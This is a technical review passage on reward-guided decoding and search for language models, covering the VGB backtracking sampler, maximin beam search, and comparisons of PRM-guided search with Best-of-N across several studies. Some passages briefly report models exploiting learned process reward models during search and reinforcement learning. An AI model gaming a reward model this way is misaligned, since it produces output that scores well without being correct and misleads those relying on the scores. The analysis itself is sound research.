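Suppose the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in the letter a by 10% and scores all others exactly. The decoder now picks a with probability $1.1/2.1 = 0.524$. Over 400 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 200 to 209.5, which is about one standard deviation (10). Over 10,000 letters, it rises by 238, which is nearly five standard deviations (50 each). The intended and actual distributions of the count overlap by about 63% at 400 letters and by about 2% at 10,000.

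Although no individual score is more than 10% off and every response is still correct, the distribution of responses shifts, making some correct responses far too common and others far too rare. For an error of relative size $\varepsilon$, the shift grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the response length. The scorer would therefore have to become more accurate as responses got longer to keep the shift the same.

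Late information causes a different failure. In another example from the paper, the reward is the share of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and at the chosen temperature, an exact sampler would write a 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the correct score for the prefix one token shorter, so the score reflects each token only after the decoder has committed to it. Both possible next tokens therefore get the same score, and the decoder writes 1s only half the time, as if it had no scorer.

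### Does consistency prevent accumulation?

The scores in the letter task are inconsistent. A prefix's score should equal the average score of its one-letter extensions under the base model. For a prefix that ends in b, the scorer gives the exact value, but the average score of its extensions is 5% higher.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the sampler's error when scores are consistent, meaning they have no such contradictions. If every score is within a factor $\kappa$ of the true one, the bound is proportional to response length for arbitrary scores but doesn't depend on length for consistent ones. Implicit process rewards are consistent by construction when the reference model is also the base model. They offer this as an explanation for earlier findings that implicit scores work better for token-level guidance.

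The guarantee is weak when whole responses are scored badly, because $\kappa$ must also cover those errors. For example, a trained model might write *a* with probability 0.524 and *b* otherwise. Its implicit scores are consistent, but guiding the base model with them produces the same skewed distribution as above. The bound allows this because the scorer overrates a response of 400 *a*'s by a factor of more than 100 million, which makes $\kappa$ very large. Consistency stops errors from growing during decoding, but they can still accumulate in the model's own probabilities.

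### VGB: a sampler that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that can backtrack. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and finished responses at the leaves. VGB takes a random walk on this tree, adding or deleting one token at a time.

Let $\hat G$ be the learned estimate of $G$, the quantity behind the soft value, which is the probability of success when rewards are 0 or 1. From the prefix $y_{\le t}$, the walk chooses among its possible moves in proportion to these weights:

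- adding the token $v$: $\;p(v \mid x, y_{\le t})\,\hat G(x, y_{\le t}, v)$
- deleting the last token: $\;\hat G(x, y_{\le t})$

The walk weights token additions the same way ordinary token reweighting does, so deletion is the only new move. It can only add tokens at the root and only delete them at a finished response. For technical reasons, the version in the proofs also stays in place half the time.

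Suppose a prefix has a score of 0.6, but its extensions have an average score of 0.1 under the base model. The walk deletes the last token with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.1) = 0.86$. The extensions' low scores show that the scorer overrated the prefix, and VGB can use this later evidence to backtrack. With exact scores, a prefix's score always equals the average score of its extensions, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or backward.

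### Why errors in prefix scores cancel out

To see where the walk spends its time, give the link between a prefix and each of its one-token extensions the weight

$$p(y_{\le t+1} \mid x)\,\hat G(x, y_{\le t+1}),$$

where $y_{\le t+1}$ is the extension. Multiplying the weight for adding the token by the base probability of the shorter prefix gives this number. Multiplying the weight for deleting it by the base probability of the longer prefix gives the same number. VGB is therefore a random walk on a network of weighted links, and in the long run such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links.

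A finished response has only one link, which leads back to the prefix one token shorter. The link's weight is $p(y \mid x)\,\hat G(x,y)$. If $\hat G$ is exact for finished responses, this equals $p(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which is the reward-tilted distribution up to a constant factor. The weight doesn't depend on the scores of unfinished prefixes. In the letter task, every response without a *c* has the same link weight, so overrating prefixes that end in *a* has no lasting effect.

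Errors in prefix scores affect how long the walk needs to reach this long-run behavior. The main theorem assumes exact rewards for finished responses and prefix scores within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, in either direction. The walk then needs a number of steps proportional to

$$T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Scores that are off by up to a factor of two could thus require 16 times as many steps as exact scores, but the final distribution would be the same.

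The walk also has to stop at a finished response, and the theorem guarantees only a roughly $1/T$ chance of that. Repeating the walk until it succeeds raises the total to about $T^3$ steps, although a modified walk that spends more time at finished responses needs only about $T^2$. For a 400-token response, $T^2$ is 160,000 steps, compared with 400 for ordinary sampling.

When exact final rewards are unavailable, as in dialogue, VGB can't recover the exact target distribution. A second theorem covers this case, assuming the prefix scores' relative errors are small on average over the target distribution. It guarantees only that, after a number of steps that grows with $T^5$, VGB gives most of the responses typical of that distribution a reasonable share of their target probability.

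Training on sampled completions doesn't guarantee such scores. Suppose exactly one string of 40 binary tokens is correct, and the scorer outputs zero for every prefix of up to 20 tokens. Its error on those prefixes is never more than one in a million, so it adds almost nothing to a squared-error loss. But the sampler has to guess the first 20 tokens with no guidance, and no backtracking rule can make up for the missing information.

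### VGB on bracket sequences and Python tests

In the experiments, VGB stops at the first finished response it reaches. This saves a lot of time, but the proof of exact sampling doesn't cover it, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the results.

For the bracket experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on balanced sequences of 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round. They gave it a beginning with 16 round brackets, which was unlike its training data, and it completed the sequence correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained the scorer on 10,000 of the model's completions. The table shows results for 3,000 responses per method, without a true reward at the end. A step is roughly one token written or deleted.

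| Method | Correct | Distinct correct responses | Steps per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guided sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always taking the best candidate was the most accurate method, but it produced few different answers. VGB was nearly as accurate and kept the variety of guided sampling. The momentum version, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, needed about a fifth as many steps. In a similar test, guided sampling often made its first mistake between the fourth and eighth tokens, and the scores then dropped quickly, which gave backtracking an early sign of the mistake.

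VGB used 23 times as many steps as token-by-token sampling. The table would have been more useful if it included a method that used the same number of steps to generate 23 guided samples and returned the one with the highest final score.

A second test measured how closely the methods matched the target distribution, this time with true rewards at the end. For all 12 beginnings, VGB reproduced the positions of opening brackets more accurately than token-by-token sampling, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. But because the final check was available, the researchers could also get the exact distribution by sampling from the unguided model until it wrote a correct response. That took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. The momentum version of VGB took fewer steps but lost most of the advantage in matching the distribution.

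The Python task was to write a valid test for a function that appends an item to a list, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base model. VGB and token-by-token sampling again both had true rewards at the end. VGB matched the target distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods used a similar mix of object types, and about 37% of the tests from each were distinct. In a related experiment, VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the scorer used only the base model's internal state at the latest token instead of an average over the response.

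These results support the idea that backtracking reduces the effect of scoring errors. But they come from responses of at most 32 tokens, and the compute needed for backtracking rises steeply with length.

### Maximin search and its noise model

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, keep beam search but change which prefixes it retains. They model a score as the true value plus a fixed, bounded bias and normally distributed noise that is independent for every prefix. In this model, both errors shrink or stay the same as the solution proceeds, because early steps are harder to judge.

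Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a search keeping one prefix will pick a flawed one. For a given cutoff score, the bound is the probability that noise leaves every viable prefix below the cutoff, multiplied by the probability that noise lifts at least one flawed prefix above it. The bound rises with the number of flawed prefixes and the amount of noise, and falls with the number of viable prefixes and the gap in quality. In the earlier example with 15 flawed competitors, the bound is 20%, about half the true failure rate of 41%. A corollary multiplies the survival probabilities over all steps, as in the example with 20 prunings.

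Taken literally, the theorem's definition of a viable prefix includes nearly every prefix, which is also the weakness of the best-completion score with right-or-wrong rewards. The analysis makes more sense if a "flawed" prefix is one from which the base model rarely recovers, but then losing the last viable prefix makes success unlikely rather than impossible.

Assuming independent noise is a more serious simplification. Candidates in a beam often share most of their text, so a scorer that misses an error in one will probably miss it in the others. If each of four flawed prefixes had an independent 10% chance of outscoring the viable one, all four would do so in one search in 10,000. If they shared the same scoring error, all four would do so in one search in ten. Assuming independence makes a wide beam look much safer than it is. The normal distribution also makes very large errors rare,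 which rules out the blind spots that make a larger search harmful. Joo and Klabjan say they use this noise model only for the theorem and treat correlated errors separately.

### Selecting for both score and diversity

For correlated errors, they assume that the scorer makes similar mistakes on similar prefixes. They measure similarity by the angle between the PRM's internal representations of two prefixes and convert it to a number $K_{ij}$, which is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 for very different ones. The search then keeps the set $S$ of $m$ prefixes that maximizes

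$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of prefix $i$ and $B$ limits the size of the scorer's errors. The second term is the largest total error the set could have if errors vary smoothly with the representation. The formula therefore maximizes the set's total value in the worst case, which explains the name maximin.

Suppose the search keeps two prefixes and $B = 0.3$. Two of the candidates are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.95 and scores of 0.80 and 0.78. A third scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.2 to the first. The near-copies have a total score of 1.58, which falls to 0.99 after a penalty of 0.59. The first and third prefixes have a total of 1.50, which falls to 1.04 after a penalty of 0.46. Maximin search therefore keeps the first and third prefixes, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the near-copies.

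Checking every set is impractical for large beams, since there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 prefixes from 64. The algorithm instead builds several good sets step by step, improves them by swapping one prefix at a time, and keeps the best one. This adds about 0.3% to the running time.

The penalty addresses a different problem from the one in the main theorem. The theorem covers a search that keeps only one prefix, where the penalty is the same for every choice and so changes nothing. The penalty also does not directly detect an isolated prefix that ranks first because of independent noise.

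Another theorem in the paper shows when the penalty does help. Suppose a beam of four contains only flawed prefixes, with pairwise similarities of at least 0.9, and the best viable prefix has a similarity of at most 0.4 to each of them. With $B = 0.3$, the flawed set can't be the best choice if the viable prefix scores within 0.11 of the lowest-scoring flawed one. The penalty can therefore bring in a viable prefix that narrowly misses the beam, but not one with a very low score.

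The right value of $B$ depends on the scorer's true errors, which a developer usually doesn't know. The researchers estimate $B$ from the largest variation among step scores within a solution. This estimate is rough because a scorer can be consistently and confidently wrong. Reliability estimates like those of BetaPRM might give a better value, but the paper doesn't test them.

### What maximin search improves

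The experiments used two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. At each step, the generator wrote four continuations of every prefix, and the search kept a quarter of the results. The table shows accuracy first for ordinary PRM-guided beam search and then for maximin search, with 16 or 64 candidates per step. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and each year's set has only 30 problems.

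| Generator, candidates | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 87.4% → 88.9% | 72.4% → 76.8% | 8.9% → 16.7% | 13.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen, 64 | 87.5% → 89.3% | 76.6% → 78.8% | 15.6% → 16.7% | 17.8% → 17.8% |
| Phi, 16 | 88.9% → 89.8% | 63.2% → 63.8% | 4.4% → 8.9% | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Phi, 64 | 91.4% → 91.2% | 66.4% → 70.2% | 7.8% → 8.9% | 6.7% → 7.8% |

Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search achieves average relative gains of 17% to 35% over PRM-guided search, and the best result of any method in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. The accuracies printed in the paper give smaller average relative gains, from 3% to 28% depending on the generator and number of candidates. Most of the largest gains come from AIME, where a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% means between one and two more problems solved. Averaged over all 16 settings, maximin search gained about 2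 percentage points in accuracy. Some AIME results in the paper's text differ from those in its table, so the 17% to 35% figures may come from other runs.

The MATH-500 results are the most useful because the test is larger and the gains aren't tiny, ranging from 0.6 to 4.4 points with an average of 2.8. These gains are worthwhile for a change that requires no training and almost no computation, though it does not come close to eliminating scoring errors.

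The researchers also added independent normal noise to the scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. At a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. The penalty isn't designed for independent noise, but it probably helped because noise increases the variation among step scores, which raises $B$ and makes the search rely more on diversity and less on the scores. A developer would still need to test the method on the scorer's own errors, because an error that affects every step equally would not raise $B$.

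## Guided search compared with choosing among finished responses

A simple alternative to guided search is to spend the same computation generating full responses and choosing among them. Earlier results are mixed. Setlur and colleagues' beam search matched Best-of-128 with a fraction of the compute, but Best-of-N beat PARGS on two of three tasks, and SP-PRM had its best dialogue results with Best-of-64.

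Most comparisons measure compute by the number of generations, so a beam search with $N$ candidates per round counts the same as $N$ finished responses. This measure leaves out the scorer's compute and the time spent waiting for scores during search.

### Budget and difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an early, often-cited comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the base model and MATH-500 as the test. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even Best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspect that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were too unlike PaLM's, so they trained a PRM on sampled completions instead, as in Math-Shepherd.

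With a budget of $N$, one version of their beam search samples $N$ first steps, keeps the best quarter, and samples four continuations of each. A lookahead version extends every candidate by up to one or three more steps and uses the PRM's score at the end of the extension. With three extra steps, each candidate takes four times as much compute, so a search with the same budget can consider only a quarter as many. All the methods choose their final answer by a vote weighted by the PRM's scores.

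At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than choosing among finished solutions. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 generations, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search was generally the least accurate method for a given budget. Some solutions found by search showed signs of over-optimization, such as repetitive steps with little content or arguments only one or two steps long.

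These averages combine opposite trends for problems of different difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while choosing among finished solutions did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search was consistently better. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

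A calculation shows why difficulty matters so much. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the base model gets each half correct with probability $a$. Best-of-16 writes 16 whole solutions. A search writes 16 first halves, keeps one, and writes 16 second halves for it, which takes the same number of tokens. Assume both methods recognize a correct solution once it is finished, and that no second half can repair an incorrect first half. The last column shows how often the scorer must pick a correct first half, when there is one, for the search to match Best-of-16.

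| $a$ | Best-of-16 | Search with perfect scores | Scorer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 66% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 6% |

On the easy problem, Best-of-16 leaves no room for improvement, so any scoring error makes the search worse. On the harder problem with $a = 0.1$, even a poor scorer is enough, since choosing at random would succeed 12% of the time. On the hardest problem, both methods nearly always fail.

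Snell and colleagues then chose the best search method separately for each difficulty level. With 16 generations, this nearly matched Best-of-N with 64. However, estimating difficulty took 2,048 solutions per problem, eight times as many as the largest search used, and the comparison does not count them. A developer could therefore hope for the fourfold reduction in generations if difficulty were known in advance.

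### A test on 23 sets of problems

In October 2025, Cinquin and colleagues reported a less favorable result for tree search. The table shows average accuracy over their 23 sets of mathematics problems and the total number of tokens that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated. Greedy search keeps one prefix; beam search keeps four and samples six continuations of each.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
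|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 202 |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

The differences between Best-of-8 and the last three methods were not statistically significant. Beam search used about 2.5 times as many tokens as Best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search used about 11 times as many, but neither was more accurate on average. Greedy search with six candidates used fewer tokens than Best-of-8 but was 1.1 points less accurate, and more than tripling its token use didn't improve its accuracy.

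One odd result lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, it scored 31.7%, against 74.0% for Best-of-8 and 43.0% for the next-worst method. This looks more like a technical fault than a weakness of the search. Without this set, tree search would average 73.0% and Best-of-8 72.6%, a gain of only 0.4 points for 11 times the tokens.

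Many of the sets were also easy for this generator, with Best-of-8 above 90% on seven of them. The hardest were AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 60 problems in total. Best-of-8 solved 9 of these, beam search with cumulative scores solved 14, and Monte Carlo tree search solved 15. Only 13 problems had a right answer among the eight finished solutions, so each search solved at least one problem that all eight got wrong. The numbers are small and the searches had larger budgets, but the pattern matches the earlier finding that search helps most when the base model seldom succeeds.

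### Distance from the end and depth

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the disappointing averages to the PRM. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were therefore less informative in the early steps, although the paper's description of reliability that "degrades with reasoning depth" suggests that they get worse as a solution goes on.

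The two descriptions are easy to confuse because long solutions have more steps that are far from the end. A prefix ten steps from the end could end at the second step of a 12-step solution or the twentieth step of a 30-step one. The average solution in this experiment had fewer than ten steps, so the 0.37 figure comes only from the longer solutions, which probably answer harder problems. Separating the effects would require comparing prefixes at the same distance from the end in solutions of different lengths.

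Some of the decline in correlation would occur even with a perfect scorer. If the base model is equally likely to succeed or fail from every early prefix, the exact value is 0.5 for all of them, and a constant can't correlate with anything. The decline alone doesn't prove that the PRM estimates values badly. The results on finished solutions are stronger evidence, because at least one of the eight solutions was right on 79.8% of problems, but the PRM chose a right one on only 72.7%.

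The PRM's training may partly explain why it guides search poorly. Its developers used the filtered labels described earlier to train it to judge whether steps are correct, but guiding a search requires predicting how a solution is likely to end. Its scores for finished solutions also correlated better with correctness on MATH, which supplied some of its training problems, than on most other sets. All these results come from one generator and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from other PRMs with the same weaknesses, but they did not test any.

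### Guiding long reasoning

Models trained to reason at length are a harder case for a step-based PRM. A response from a DeepSeek reasoning model typically contains hundreds of line breaks, many in the middle of a thought, so labelling every line would be expensive and not very meaningful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid steps altogether. They trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters as follows:

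1. Sample 14 responses to each problem from four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.
2. Cut each response at four random points, and have the smallest model complete it from there.
3. Label each completion as correct, incorrect or unfinished at the limit of 16,384 tokens.
4. Discard problems on which all 56 completions failed.
5. Train the value model to predict the label from every token of the completion.

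This produced 2.5 million labelled completions for about 45,000 problems. The researchers wanted more cuts near the beginning, where outcomes are harder to predict. But their published formula makes the probability of a cut after token $i$ proportional to $\sqrt{i}$, so late cuts are more likely.

A beam search generates text in blocks of 4,096 tokens, with two continuations of each prefix, and ends with a vote weighted by the value model. A response has at most four blocks, so the search makes very few decisions, each based on thousands of new tokens. Shorter blocks, which require more decisions, lowered accuracy.

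The table compares this search with a weighted vote among 256 independent responses. Both columns use the same generator, scorer and number of generations, so the difference isolates the effect of scoring prefixes. Accuracy is an average over 120 problems from four high-school competitions. A plain majority vote reached 39.7%.

| Scorer | Weighted vote | Guided search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
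| New value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on the same problems | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| PRM tested by Cinquin and colleagues | 39.8% | 40.2% |

With the new value model, search added 2.5 points, or about three problems, which isn't much larger than the reported uncertainties. When the researchers ran the same search but picked blocks at random, accuracy was lower at every budget, which supports the gain. Search did not bring the same benefit when the final answer came from the single highest-scoring response instead of a vote.

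Search added almost nothing with the two older PRMs, which agrees with the results of Cinquin and colleagues. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that these PRMs had not been trained on anything like the generator's long reasoning. Their own value model also helped less when the generator's output was less like the value model's training data. With its guidance, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4%, compared with 50.5% for a plain vote, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.0%, compared with 59.6%. On AIME 2025, the guided 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6%, below the plain vote's 67.0%. Because the plain vote doesn't use the scorer, these comparisons don't show how much of each gain came from search and how much from weighting the final vote.

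The value model may also help by steering the search away from responses that run out of space before reaching an answer. As many as half of the unguided model's responses reached the length limit, and guided responses were 12% shorter on average. A scorer that learned "unfinished" as a separate outcome would give higher scores to prefixes that lead to an answer before the limit. This differs from identifying better mathematics, and the benefit might shrink with a higher limit.

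The paper underestimates the compute needed for scoring. It reports that scoring takes 0.024% as much compute as generation for the smallest generator, but it counts only one token per block. The value model has to read the whole block, so a scorer the size of the generator does roughly as much arithmetic as the generator. A weighted vote needs the same scoring compute, so the comparison in the table is still fair, but guided search saves less compute over a plain vote than the paper reports. The abstract also gives the 45.7% result for 64 generations, while the results table gives it for 256.

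### Tokens, time and the move from mathematics to code

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, presented by Chen, Wang and colleagues at AAAI 2026, found a clearer advantage for search. It compared methods on mathematics problems, giving each the same generation budget. As the budget grew, Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate, followed by beam search, Best-of-N and majority voting. Under a short time limit, however, Best-of-N did best, and Monte Carlo tree search overtook it only with more time.

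The problems came from MATH-500 and PRM800K, which are close to the PRM's training data. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Cinquin and colleagues, whose Monte Carlo tree search also slightly outperformed Best-of-8 on MATH alone, at 89.1% against 88.2%. But their search needed far more tokens, so the two studies' results still differ on its efficiency.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a PRM trained on mathematics can choose among computer programs. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of programming tasks. Both PRMs started from a 72-billion-parameter language model.

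| Model writing the programs | One attempt | Majority vote | PRM trained on code | PRM trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

The mathematics PRM did at least as well as the one trained on code, but similarity to the training data may still matter. The mathematics labels may have been better, because they had passed a filter that required several language models to agree on where each error was. The underlying language model had also learned a great deal about code before either PRM was trained. These results are for finished programs, and transfer may be harder for partial ones.

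The gain over majority voting fell from almost 5 points with the smallest generator to about 1 point with QwQ-32B-Preview, the only one of the three generators trained to reason at length.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards

The most influential argument against PRMs came from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process rewards and Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts, and gives three reasons for dropping process rewards. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a model trained by reinforcement learning will exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

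Tree search failed for related reasons. DeepSeek wanted to train both the generator and the value model on solutions found by the search, over repeated rounds, as in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and when the researchers capped the number per prefix, the search could get stuck with mediocre ones. The value model was also hard to train, and without a good one the system did not keep improving from round to round.

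These reasons concern training the generator, not guiding a frozen one. According to the report, PRMs still rank finished responses well and can assist a guided search, and tree search can improve results when a trained value model is available. The report also says its failed attempts don't show that either approach cannot work.

The report's other results give a stronger reason to doubt guided search. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 with a single attempt. Majority voting raised this to 86.7%, and 90.0% of the problems had a right answer among 64 attempts. A perfect scorer choosing among those attempts could have beaten the vote by only 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30. A search could beat that scorer only by solving problems that all 64 independent attempts had missed.

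A model that reasons at length can also do part of an external search itself, because it can detect a mistake, go back and try another method within one response. On a set of 2024 competition problems, one such model used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so it already adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty. Voting was not a substitute for this ability in GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. Voting over 64 samples per problem raised its score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

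### Evidence from 2026

Little direct evidence from 2026 covers PRM-guided search with models that reason at length, and much of the work still uses models that write short solutions. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) treats long reasoning and external search as separate ways to spend computation and studies external search. It reports that Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-based search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of mathematics problems. One response from the larger model takes roughly as much arithmetic as 11 responses of the same length from the smaller one, so the search saves arithmetic only if it generates less text than those 11 responses contain, and the PRM's own computation lowers that limit further.

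*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested its PRM in both beam search and Best-of-N. Averaged over six generators and budgets from 8 to 128, the PRM was slightly more accurate in Best-of-N than the one Cinquin and colleagues used, although the latter scored higher on ProcessBench.

*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) adapts guided search to reasoning models by choosing a direction for the reasoning before the model writes it out. At certain points the model pauses, and the system compares several possible ways to continue. One learned estimator, trained with a stronger model as its teacher, rates the potential of each direction, and another predicts how much of the solution will be complete. Choosing this early could save the thousands of tokens that a block-by-block search uses on each rejected candidate.

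Most effort has gone into training. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement learning uses the most compute of any training method after pretraining, and that process reward models are expensive and difficult to train. They cite DeepSeek's report for the difficulty, so they don't confirm it independently. The best available test of guided search on long reasoning is therefore still the one by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, whose largest guided model has 14 billion parameters and is far weaker than current systems.

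### When each approach is the better choice

The case for guided search is strongest when the base model can sometimes write each part of a solution but rarely gets all the parts right in one attempt. Small models are more often in this position, which fits uPRM's finding that tree search helped small models and hurt larger ones. But the AIME results suggest that a strong model can be in the same position on a hard enough problem, so the case for guided search depends on the model's success rate on the particular problem rather than on its size.

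A larger budget doesn't consistently favor search over Best-of-N. As the budget grew, the advantage of beam search shrank for Snell and colleagues, but the advantage of Monte Carlo tree search increased in the AAAI study. The quality of the scorer could explain both results, since extra candidates help only if the scorer rarely makes large errors. This also applies to Best-of-N, which *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* treats as a beam search with a single round. But scoring errors can affect Best-of-N only once, when it chooses among complete responses, while they can affect a search in every round, even with the maximin rule.

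How closely a scorer's training data resembles the text it will score seems to matter more than the scorer's size. Snell and colleagues had to replace a PRM trained on another model's solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter value model trained on long reasoning guided such reasoning better than two 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on short solutions. A developer who has an off-the-shelf PRM and an unfamiliar generator, or who needs answers quickly, should therefore start by choosing among finished responses.

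A search can also work without a reward model scoring partial responses. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* analyzes a beam search that relies on the base model's own estimated probabilities until the response is complete, and only then uses a reward model. It proves that this kind of search can outperform Best-of-N, so when beam search with a PRM does better than Best-of-N, the PRM's scores aren't necessarily the reason. The random-block test in the value-guided search paper is a good way to check how much the scores themselves contribute.

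Before building a guided search, a developer can sample perhaps 16 finished responses to each of a few hundred problems with known answers. If many problems have a right answer among the 16 that isn't selected by the scorer or the vote, the first thing to improve is the selection method. If few problems have a right answer at all, better selection can't help much, and guided search is worth testing against Best-of-N with the same scorer and number of tokens.
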